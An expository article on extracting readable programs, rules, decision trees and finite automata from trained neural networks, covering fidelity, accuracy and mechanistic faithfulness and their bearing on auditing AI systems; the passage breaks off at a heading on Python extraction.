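# Turning trained neural networks into explicit programs: effects on oversight and on capability

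## What it means to turn a trained network into a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Training sets these numbers automatically, and nobody writes down the rules the network uses to sort images or continue a sentence. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to recover such rules by turning trained networks into lists of if-then rules, decision trees, formulas or ordinary code that do all or part of the same job. This work is generally called extraction.

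### Weights, activations and training

Networks consist of layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A common choice for this function is relu(z), the larger of z and 0. The result is the unit's activation, which units in the next layer take as an input. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with the network's input.

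Training usually starts from random weights. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the units, but not the weights.

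Programmers write ordinary software as source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explained that training a neural network goes straight from a goal to the finished parameters, without ever producing source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the network's weights to the binary and its activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs.

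Source code can show a reader what a program's values mean and how it reaches a decision. Suppose a bank's program has a line that refuses any applicant whose `income` falls below `minimum_income`. A reader knows from the variable names what the numbers stand for. The steps run one at a time in a stated order, and anyone who wants to know why the program refused an applicant can look up the branch it took. A network trained to make the same refusals has unlabeled weights and activations, and a refusal may be the sum of thousands of small products, with no single place where it happens.

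Extracting a program from a trained network aims to produce a description that is short enough to read and written in terms a person can name. Every network already runs as code of a sort, but printing out its arithmetic would not help much. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Olah attributes the difficulty to the variables, since a statement such as `y = x + 5` means nothing until one knows what x and y are. The description must also be short because a programmer can understand software that accepts an astronomical number of inputs only when the code is far shorter than a list of what happens on each of them.

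### A network small enough to read in full

In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that a single unit of a simple kind cannot compute certain elementary functions of two inputs. One of these is "exactly one input is 1", which programmers call exclusive or. Two layers are enough for it. Jurafsky and Martin give a suitable network, after an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, with weights set by hand for the purpose of illustration:

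```
h1 = relu(x1 + x2)
h2 = relu(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

(Their version also applies relu to y, which makes no difference for inputs between 0 and 1.) When the inputs are bits, h1 counts the ones and h2 gives the excess over one. Subtracting the excess twice makes the output 0 when both inputs are 1. A reader has to supply the terms "count" and "excess", because the network contains only a few 1s, a −1 and a −2.

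Someone who had worked this out might replace the whole network with one line of code, `return x1 != x2`, which gives 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are equal.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Network output y | Code output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The code matches the network on all four pairs of bits and fails on the last row. When both inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, the two outputs almost never agree exactly, but they agree about 75% of the time if the network's output is first rounded to the nearest whole number. How well the code matches the network therefore depends on which inputs are used and what counts as agreement, and a claim that a program is faithful to a network is incomplete unless it specifies both. A person can check every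 case when the inputs are two bits, but a language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could ever run, so any such claim about one rests on either a sample or a proof.

The same holds for parts of a network. Researchers use the word circuit for a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one identifiable computation. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) defines the circuit for a task more strictly, as the smallest part of the network that is faithful to its behaviour on that task, meaning that the behaviour persists when everything else is switched off. Suppose the small network's task is the first three rows of the table. There h2 is always 0, so deleting it has no effect, and the circuit is h1 alone. If the task also includes the fourth row, deleting h2 changes that row's output from 0 to 2, so h2 belongs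 to the circuit. Even a fixed task may have more than one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines "circuit non-uniqueness" as the case in which two different circuits in one model both preserve its performance on the same task to within a chosen tolerance.

### Fidelity, accuracy and mechanistic faithfulness

Fidelity is how often the extracted program gives the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct. In practice, it is a percentage over a set of test examples. Accuracy is how often the network or the program gives the correct output for the task. In 1995, Andrews and colleagues listed fidelity and accuracy as separate measures of the quality of extracted rules. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) adopts their criteria.

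Fidelity and accuracy are no longer the same once the network makes mistakes. Suppose the designers of the small network had wanted "at least one input is 1". The network is then wrong on the input (1, 1), where it outputs 0, and its accuracy on bits is 75%. The code `x1 != x2` repeats the mistake, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 75%. The code `x1 or x2` has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 75%. It is the better software but the worse description of the network, because it gives the right answer in the one case where the network fails. A person who read it to look for the network's faults would find none.

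Neither measure concerns how the program arrives at its outputs. A program is mechanistically faithful if it goes through the same intermediate steps as the network, and researchers establish this by intervening on the steps. Consider two programs for the example:

```
Program A                       Program B
count  = x1 + x2                only_first  = x1 and not x2
excess = max(count - 1, 0)      only_second = x2 and not x1
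return count - 2*excess         return only_first or only_second
```

Both programs have perfect fidelity on bits. On the input (1, 1), forcing h2 to 0 changes the network's output from 0 to 2, and forcing `excess` to 0 in program A does the same. Program B has no variable that behaves this way. Both of its intermediate values are already 0 on (1, 1), and no setting of them makes it return 2. It computes the right function through different steps. A program can also reproduce one of the network's steps and still give the wrong output, as a program that only returned `count` would on (1, 1).

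A program that computes its outputs differently from the original network may match it on the tested inputs but differ on others. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The original layer computes absolute values, using two relu units for each number, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). Olah trained a transcoder, a stand-in that learns to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping few of its own units active at a time. When one data point made up 5% of the training examples, the transcoder developed a unit that responded to that point and produced the whole answer for it at once. The transcoder had memorised the point, which the original layer treats like any other input. The note is informal and the setting artificial, but the original mechanism is known exactly, so there is no doubt that the transcoder used a different one.

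Nobody has such an answer key for real language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for Anthropic's models from "cross-layer transcoders", whose units can feed into several later layers. For a single prompt, they could correct the stand-in so that its outputs matched the model's exactly. When they disturbed both at the same point, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one way this can happen. In a small Boolean network with a known mechanism, such transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The rule extraction literature has a related notion, "internal fidelity", which *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes as notably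 hard to assess. Ordinary fidelity only requires counting matching outputs, which is probably why researchers report it much more often.

### An exact rewriting, a simplified program, a surrogate

"Extraction" covers products of quite different standing. An exact rewriting reproduces the network on every input. The small network has one:

```
s = x1 + x2
if s <= 0: return 0
if s <= 1: return s
return 2 - s
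```

This works because each relu unit is either off, with an activation of 0, or on, and then it outputs its total unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network is a linear formula. Two units allow four patterns, but only three occur here, because h2 is never on while h1 is off. With n units there may be up to 2ⁿ patterns, so the exact program can become far too long for anyone to read. Researchers have done the conversion for networks of modest size. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) converts a network into an equivalent decision tree, and *NN2Rules* (2022) produces a complete list of rules that agrees with the network 100% of the time by design. The list is therefore as accurate as the network and makes the same mistakes.

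A simplified program is easier to read but matches the network less closely. *NN2Rules*, for example, also offers a shorter selection from its full list of rules, which is easier to understand and has lower fidelity. The residual is whatever the simplified program fails to reproduce. It may sometimes be noise, and on the datasets in *NN2Rules* the first few rules account for most of the fidelity. But the residual can also include the part of the behaviour that a safety reviewer would most want to understand. Ameisen and colleagues' diagrams of a model's computation contain "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. When they gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

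A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, in its purest form using only the network's outputs. An early example is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree from the answers. TREPAN doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it works on many kinds of network, and Craven and Shavlik reported that its trees had high fidelity. However, such a tree provides no evidence about the network's internal steps. Millière and Buckner make the general point that input-output behaviour is insufficient evidence of mechanism. Someone could have written the one-line program `x1 != x2` after studying the hidden units or after seeing only the four outputs, and a reader couldn't tell which from the code.

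### Reading the program and running it

People can read an extracted program to understand the network, or run it in place of the network or one of its parts. If they only read it, the network keeps running as before, so an error in the program misleads them but doesn't change the system's behaviour. If they run it, an error does change the system's behaviour, but the program accurately describes the part of the system it has taken over, because it is what now runs there.

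In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) built surrogates for attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how strongly each word draws on other words in the text. They had a second language model write short Python functions that imitate the heads' attention patterns. The researchers used these functions both as explanations that people can read and as replacements for the heads. When they replaced a quarter of the heads across three small models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. That increase is encouraging if the goal is to explain the model, but rather large for a product.

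The hope for oversight is mainly that people could read the extracted code, audit AI systems much as they audit other software, and find dangerous behaviour before it did harm. The worry about capability is mainly that running the extracted programs might make AI systems faster, cheaper or more able, while the residual stayed as opaque as the original network.

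## Extracting rules and decision trees

The earliest extraction methods turned networks into if-then rules, the form in which the expert systems of the 1980s stored human knowledge. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Gallant, who in 1988 used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system and wrote a routine that justified its conclusions with rules. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on such methods, a large share of them from the 1990s. Publications then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had also fallen, but have increased again in recent years.

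### Types of method and criteria of quality

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure, and most later reviews have kept their terms. Decompositional methods use the weights to produce rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine these into rules relating the inputs to the output. Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record the outputs and fit rules to the pairs, without using the network's internal structure. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches, examining the internal units but stating their rules directly in terms of inputs and outputs. In 1998 Tickle and colleagues added a further category, mainly for methods that extract finite automata from recurrent networks.

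The 1995 survey also set out four criteria for the extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training runs classify the test examples the same way. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule, which captures length but not whether the terms mean anything to the reader.

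### Rules for a single unit

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates the decompositional approach with one unit. It has five inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Three rules describe it completely:

```
if x1 and x2 and x3:      return 1
if x1 and x2 and not x5:  return 1
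if x1 and x3 and not x5:  return 1
return 0
```

In the second rule, x1 and x2 contribute 10. When x5 is off, no other input can lower the sum, so the values of x3 and x4 make no difference. Without the condition on x5, the rule would be false, because the sum could drop to 6.

A program can find such rules by searching through combinations of conditions. With n inputs there are 3ⁿ combinations, since a rule may require an input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. For a single unit, the signs of the weights reduce this to 2ⁿ, because an input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards 1. With 20 inputs, this leaves about a million combinations instead of 3.5 billion. Early programs cut the search further by limiting the number of conditions in a rule.

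Checking a candidate rule against a whole network is harder than checking it against one unit. A method that Saito and Nakano published in 1988 tried each candidate on only two inputs, so it could accept rules that were too general. Gallant's later program fixed the inputs named in the rule, let the others vary, and calculated the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. If the output stayed on the right side of the threshold over its whole range, the rule was certain to hold. But the program rejected some valid rules because it treated the hidden units as if they varied independently of one another. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, obtained narrower ranges with linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, and could therefore confirm more rules. Zhou lists Thrun's method as pedagogical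 because its rules run straight from inputs to outputs, but it needs the weights to calculate the ranges, so the categories of 1995, though useful, do not separate methods cleanly.

Lists of rules that join conditions only with "and" soon become long. Suppose a unit has three inputs of weight 2 and a threshold of 3. One active input contributes 2, which is below the threshold, and any two contribute 4, so the unit is on exactly when at least 2 of the 3 inputs are active. Writing this with "and" takes three rules, and "at least 5 of 10" would take 252. An M-of-N rule requires at least M of N listed conditions to hold, so it can express either case in one line. Craven's five-input unit also shrinks to one line in this form, "x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}".

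Trained weights are rarely equal, so Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, grouped similar weights into clusters and treated the inputs within a cluster as interchangeable. This left far fewer combinations to search, but it made M-of-N extraction depend on the weights forming tight clusters. If the three weights are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the rule "at least 2 of these 3" is still exactly right. If they are 3.5, 2.0 and 0.5, their average is the same, but the rule fails in two of the eight possible cases, because the first input turns the unit on by itself and the other two together do not.

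Towell and Shavlik took rules written by people, translated them into the initial weights of a neural network, trained the network on data, and then extracted the revised rules. The weights started out in clusters because they came from rules, and they remained fairly clustered after training. The extracted rules closely matched the accuracy of the networks and were better than those from earlier extraction methods. Craven and Shavlik later extended the approach to ordinary networks by changing the training objective to favour clustered weights.

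Craven criticized methods that need special training, including his own. People may want to understand a standard network because it performs best. Rules from a specially trained network do not help them, since that network may have learned something different. Decompositional methods, which write rules for every unit, have further weaknesses. Most treat each hidden unit as either on or off, although hidden units often use intermediate values. A meaningful feature may also be spread across many units, so that a rule about any single unit means little. The rule set also tends to grow with the network, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated.

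### TREPAN

The TREPAN algorithm avoids these problems by ignoring the inside of the network. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) treated extraction as an ordinary task of learning the network's behaviour. The algorithm produces a decision tree. An input starts at the root, a test at each node sends it down one of the branches, and the leaf it reaches gives the class.

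1. It runs the network on all the training examples and replaces their labels with the network's answers. The network serves as an "oracle", a source that can label any input on request, and the correct labels play no further part.
2. At each node, it counts the examples that arrive there. If there are fewer than a set minimum, it makes up new inputs that satisfy every test on the way to that node and has the network label them. It draws the value of each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data.
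3. It picks the single condition that best separates the classes and then tries to improve it by adding further conditions, one at a time, to form an M-of-N test.
4. It expands the most promising leaf first, wherever in the tree that leaf is.
5. It stops at a size limit and returns whichever of the successive trees had the highest fidelity on a set of examples kept aside for this purpose.

Step 2 deals with a weakness of ordinary tree-growing algorithms, which run out of data near the bottom of the tree. One of Craven's datasets describes 303 heart patients. Five successive yes-or-no tests can split them into 32 groups averaging fewer than ten patients, too few to choose a sixth test reliably. In his main experiments, TREPAN chose each test using at least 10,000 examples.

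The measure of separation in step 3 is information gain. If a share p of the examples at a node belongs to each class, the uncertainty about the class is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes and 0 when only one class is left. The gain of a test is the average amount by which it lowers this number. For step 4, TREPAN gives each leaf N the score

```
f(N) = reach(N) * (1 - fidelity(N))
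```

where reach(N) is the share of all examples that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(N) is how often the tree agrees with the network there. A leaf that receives 40% of the examples and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives only 10% but agrees on just half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

Craven tested the algorithm on six classification tasks, with networks whose average size ranged from about 270 to 10,800 weights and biases. For comparison, he ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree directly from the training data. The figures are averages over several splits of the data. "Tests" are the nodes where the tree branches, and "conditions" are the individual comparisons within them.

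| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN tests (conditions) | C4.5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 (70.5) | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 (24.4) | 15.5 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 (68.8) | 87.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 (105.5) | 7.0 |
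| Telephone line faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 (26.3) | 35.0 |
| Party of US representatives | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 (29.7) | 11.2 |

On every task, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than the C4.5 tree, although the difference was not statistically significant on promoters and party membership. Craven deliberately chose tasks on which networks do better than trees, so the result does not carry over to tasks in general. It does show that a tree learned from a network can be more accurate than one learned directly from the network's training data.

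The fidelity figures should be compared with the agreement expected if the two models' errors were independent. For models that are 94.1% and 93.1% accurate on a two-class task, that is about 88%, so a fidelity of 94.1% on protein-coding DNA is a moderate achievement. On heart disease, the expected agreement is only about 73%, and the tree reached 96%.

The number of tests makes some of the trees look simpler than they are. The promoter tree has about 12 tests, but they contain more than 100 conditions, which few people could keep in their heads. Craven suggested that the network gives weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence, which a small tree cannot express concisely.

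He also removed parts of the algorithm one by one to measure their effect. Without M-of-N tests, trees with the same number of nodes usually had lower fidelity. Always expanding the best leaf next made almost no difference to fidelity, but it allowed finer control over tree size. The made-up inputs clearly helped on three tasks, but on telephone faults, fidelity rose from 89% to over 95% without them. The features in that dataset depend strongly on one another, and TREPAN draws them more or less independently, so it probably made up many cases unlike any real telephone line and used the tree's limited number of nodes to imitate the network on them.

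Two further experiments used networks that other researchers had built without extraction in mind. One controlled an elevator in a simulated ten-storey building and had to decide when to stop. TREPAN reduced it to a tree with four tests and 14 conditions. The tree chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of situations under three patterns of traffic, though TREPAN had used only one of them to build it. Where the two disagreed, the network had usually rated both actions about equally. (Researchers have since extracted trees from other control policies and formally verified them.) The other network predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. The tree agreed with it only about 80% of the time, and adding nodes did not help, yet simulated trading on the tree's predictions earned nearly the same profit as trading on the network's. Fidelity counts every disagreement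 equally, so it can understate how well a tree captures the decisions that matter, or overstate it if the few disagreements fall on those decisions.

### Exact trees for ReLU networks

For networks of ReLU units, a decompositional method can produce a tree that matches the network exactly. The algorithm in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* gives each hidden unit one test, whether its total is above 0. Each path from the root to a leaf determines which units are on or off, and the leaf holds the linear formula for that pattern.

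In the first layer, the tests are inequalities in the inputs themselves. In later layers, the inequality depends on the path taken so far. The small network that computes exclusive or has the hidden units h1 = relu(s) and h2 = relu(s − 1), where s = x1 + x2. Suppose a second layer contains a unit g = relu(h1 − 3·h2). Its total, written in terms of s, differs from branch to branch:

| Branch | Units that are on | Total of g | g is on when |
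|---|---|---|---|
| s > 1 | h1 and h2 | 3 − 2s | s < 1.5 |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | h1 | s | always |
| s ≤ 0 | neither | 0 | never |

The algorithm obtains these formulas by setting the outgoing weights of the inactive units to zero and multiplying out the rest. It also produces the impossible fourth branch, with h2 on and h1 off, but detects the contradiction and deletes it.

Before such deletions, the number of paths is 1,024 for 10 hidden units, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. The running times in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* grow at the same rate, by a factor of roughly a thousand for every ten extra units. On a dataset from particle physics, the conversion took 1.94 seconds for 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 and 24 days for 30.

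The finished trees for small networks have a manageable number of rules. Networks with ten hidden units gave between about 10 and 110 rules on the standard datasets. But the rules are hard to read, because each contains an inequality for every hidden unit and often another for the output. One network classified image patches as human skin or not from their red, green and blue values. An ordinary tree fitted to this network contained the rule that a patch is skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. A corresponding rule in the exact tree had 11 conditions, such as 2.75B − 1.82G − 0.81R ≤ −7.76. The researchers resorted to drawing the rules as regions on a colour chart.

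*Towards Interpretable ANNs* also compares one method of each type on the same networks. On a dataset about which way a balance scale tips, the averages were:

| Method | Type | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5, a tree fitted to the network's answers | Pedagogical | 84.6% | 19.0 | 2.9 |
| Extended C-Net, a tree fitted to the last hidden layer and traced back through the weights | Eclectic | 97.5% | 9.2 | 7.3 |
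| Exact conversion | Decompositional | 100% | 20.4 | 10.0 |

C5 tests one input at a time, so it has to approximate a slanted boundary with small steps. The other two methods can use slanted boundaries directly, which raises fidelity and can reduce the number of rules, but makes each rule longer.

Only the complete tree grows exponentially. To explain the network's answer for a single input, you can run the network, note which units are on and write down the corresponding path through the tree, which took 0.0035 seconds on average. This remains feasible for bigger networks. But with a million hidden units, an exact explanation of one answer would contain about a million inequalities, too many to be of use to a reader.

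A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. Zhou cites a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is in many cases NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Learning rules directly from the data is often NP-hard too. These results concern the worst case, and theorists have since proved that trees can be extracted efficiently under particular assumptions about the network.

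### Carrying the methods over to deep networks

El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that most of these methods suit shallow networks, though some recent ones aim at deeper models. Most also assume that inputs take a few distinct values, and decompositional methods assume the same of the hidden units after training. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) reports that researchers have rarely tried to explain deep models with rules, that most decompositional algorithms take exponential time, and that fitting an ordinary decision tree to a deep network generally gives unsatisfactory accuracy and fidelity. The largest system in Craven's experiments, a group of 20 networks that voted on telephone faults, had about 11,000 weights and biases in total, while current language models have billions.

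*Fidex and FidexGlo* extracts rules from convolutional networks, a type of deep network common in image recognition. It adds a fixed layer after the input that rounds every value to one of a limited number of levels, so the thresholds in the rules can lie only at known points. Fidex then builds a rule for one image at a time, starting with no conditions and repeatedly adding the one that most increases the rule's fidelity to the network. FidexGlo assembles a set from these rules that covers the whole dataset. The approach gave accurate results on three image tasks.

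The extracted rules refer to the input layer, which for an image means individual pixels. A doctor can dispute a rule about blood pressure and age because those quantities have meaning independently of the network. A rule that requires certain pixels to be brighter than certain values is just as explicit but much harder to dispute. Early researchers could largely assume that the variables in their rules would be understandable because their datasets were tables with named columns, but text and images don't provide such variables.

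### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

Researchers long tried to maximise fidelity and accuracy together, but Zhou showed that this is sometimes impossible. When the network gets a test example wrong, the rules can copy its answer, which lowers their accuracy, or give the correct answer, which lowers their fidelity. An earlier algorithm of Zhou's had produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting and the reverse under another, and the usual criteria gave no reason to prefer either. Several groups had also found that extracted rules can be more accurate than the network they came from. Pushing such rules to 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's.

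Zhou argues that the field had mixed up two goals. Some people use a network only to get a good model that they can read, and they should judge the extracted rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Others want to know how a particular network behaves, and they should judge the rules by fidelity and ignore accuracy. An auditor belongs to the second group, unless the owner runs the rules in place of the network.

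This resolves the dilemma in principle, but an auditor still cannot rely on overall fidelity. If a network is 99% accurate, a program that is always right has a fidelity of 99% but reproduces none of the network's errors, as happened with the code `x1 or x2` for the small network.

Craven's results show how many of a network's mistakes an extracted tree can miss. On a task with two classes, the tree and the network agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of cases both get wrong can be calculated by adding their error rates, subtracting their rate of disagreement, and halving the result. The average figures imply that the tree repeated about 91% of the network's mistakes on heart disease and about 85% on party membership. It repeated only about 58% on protein-coding DNA and 59% on promoters, despite fidelities of 94% and 89%. Someone who studied the promoter tree to find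 the network's faults would miss about four in ten of them, and would wrongly attribute errors to the network on another 7% of cases.

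## Extracting automata and Python code from recurrent networks

Rules and decision trees take a fixed list of inputs. A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time, and keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, that carries information from each step to the next. It runs the same two functions at every step:

```
h = f(h, x)    # update the hidden state with the next symbol x
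y = g(h)       # compute the output from the hidden state
```

A finite automaton works the same way, except that h can take only a fixed number of values. It has a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol, and an output for each state. People can draw a small automaton as a diagram and prove things about it with standard methods, so researchers have long tried to find one inside the network's continuous hidden state.

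### Clustering the hidden states

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple procedure and uses it on networks that track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The procedure runs the network on many sequences and makes each distinct hidden state a state of the automaton. Running the network one more step on each symbol gives the transitions, and g gives the outputs. Sequences that leave the network in exactly the same hidden state can safely share an automaton state because the network will respond identically to whatever comes next.

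In practice, hidden states are often similar without being equal, and the usual remedy is to group them into clusters. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that always lies either between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1. Two clusters then give the whole automaton:

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (start) | Near 0 | Near 1 | Even |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 0 | Odd |

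Merging similar states is riskier than merging equal ones because a small difference may grow over the following steps, in which case the cluster combines states that should be separate in the automaton.

According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and colleagues introduced clustering in 1991 and 1992. It worked very well on networks trained on artificial languages such as the Tomita grammars, seven sets of strings of 0s and 1s. One of these sets contains every string without three 0s in a row. In 1996, Casey proved that if a recurrent network robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise), it must organise its hidden states to correspond to that automaton. The theorem gives a reason to look for clusters, but it does not cover networks that have learned the language imperfectly.

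The methods of that period differed mainly in how they divided the hidden states. Omlin and Giles cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With q = 2, their networks of 8 units had at most 256 cells, but a network of 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. Others used k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k groups. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that both approaches fix the division before extraction starts and cannot detect when it is too coarse. Researchers generally had to try several values of q or k and choose among the resulting automata.

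### Learning an automaton through queries

Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as an oracle, as TREPAN does, but combined it with L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from any source that can answer two types of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a counterexample, which is a string the automaton classifies wrongly.

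Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that never have two 0s in a row. L\* begins with one state, for the empty string. Membership queries show that the network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so a single state is enough so far, and L\* proposes an automaton that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 00. From this, L\* finds that appending a 0 separates strings it had treated as alike, and it adds this as a test:

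| String | Accepted? | Accepted with a 0 appended? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Yes | A |
| 0 | Yes | No | B |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | A |
| 00 | No | No | C |
| 01 | Yes | Yes | A |
| 000 | No | No | C |
| 001 | No | No | C |

Strings with the same pair of answers share a state. In state B the last symbol was a 0, and in state C two 0s in a row have already occurred, so the automaton stays there. L\* proposes this automaton, which is correct.

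Membership queries only require running the network. Equivalence queries are the hard part, because an exact comparison of a network with an automaton is probably intractable. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a rough second automaton, which they obtain by dividing the hidden states into cells. Their program starts with a single cell and explores the network and the proposed automaton side by side, looking for two kinds of conflict:

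- The network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently. L\* receives the string as a counterexample and revises its proposal.
- Two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the proposed automaton. Say that 1 and 0 share a cell, while L\* has put them in states A and B. L\* never proposes redundant states, so some continuation must separate A from B, in this case a 0. The program runs the network on 10 and 00. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the cell was too coarse, and the program splits it in two.

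The researchers start the search with one accepted and one rejected string, and make the first split much finer than the later ones, so that the search does not stop at a trivially small automaton.

Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed automaton differ, and every state in the extracted automaton results from specific inputs to the network. A large automaton therefore suggests that the network's behaviour is complicated, whereas with the older methods it could also result from poor clustering. However, the search may miss a difference, so an accepted automaton may not be equivalent to the network.

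### Where the queries worked and where they failed

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two common types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. It recovered the correct automaton from networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages whose automata had 5 or 10 states. With a limit of 30 seconds, the method found exactly the right language for 36 of them. Most of the other automata had a fidelity above 99%, though in one case the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. Omlin and Giles's method, with q = 2 and a limit of 1,000 seconds, did not finish on the networks in the main experiments. It often produced more than 60,000 states that covered almost none of the strings of length 1,000.

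Balanced brackets are a harder test, because no finite automaton can count to an unlimited depth. L\* produced automata that were correct up to depth 1, then 2, and so on, reaching depth 8 within 400 seconds with 99.98% fidelity on the training strings. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached only depth 2 for one network and 3 for the other, with fidelities of 87% and 94%. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,700 training strings.

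Hidden faults like this turned out to be common. Three further networks had 100% accuracy on 20,000 to 40,000 training strings and on 2,000 test strings, yet the search found errors in all of them:

| Intended language | A string the network wrongly accepts | Last automaton within 400 seconds | Its fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple e-mail addresses | `25.net` | 134 states | Close to chance on the training strings |
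| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | `aca11` | 118 states | 100% on the training strings, over 99.9% on random ones |
| Simplified lists in JSON, a data format | `[S,,` | 441 states | 100% on both |

On the language with digits, L\* proposed the automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. It was easy to read and matched the network on 100% of the training and test strings. The search took another 85 seconds to find that the network accepts `aca11`, which this automaton rejects. An auditor who had stopped at the readable automaton would have described what the network's designers wanted. The automaton that captured more of the network's behaviour had 118 states.

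L\* does not tolerate noise, so when a network has failed to learn a simple language, the automaton grows until time runs out. The method is more useful for finding bugs in such a network than for turning it into a program. L\* also needs an entry in its table for every symbol, but the inputs to a recurrent network are usually vectors of real numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents an algorithm for very large or infinite alphabets. Other researchers have used clustering to extract weighted and probabilistic automata.

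*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* presents a method for producing transducers, automata that write an output string as they read the input. The method changes the network's architecture and training to make the transducers easier to extract. Craven's objection to special training does not apply here, because the researchers want an accurate transducer and use the network only to find it.

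### MIPS: from hidden states to Python

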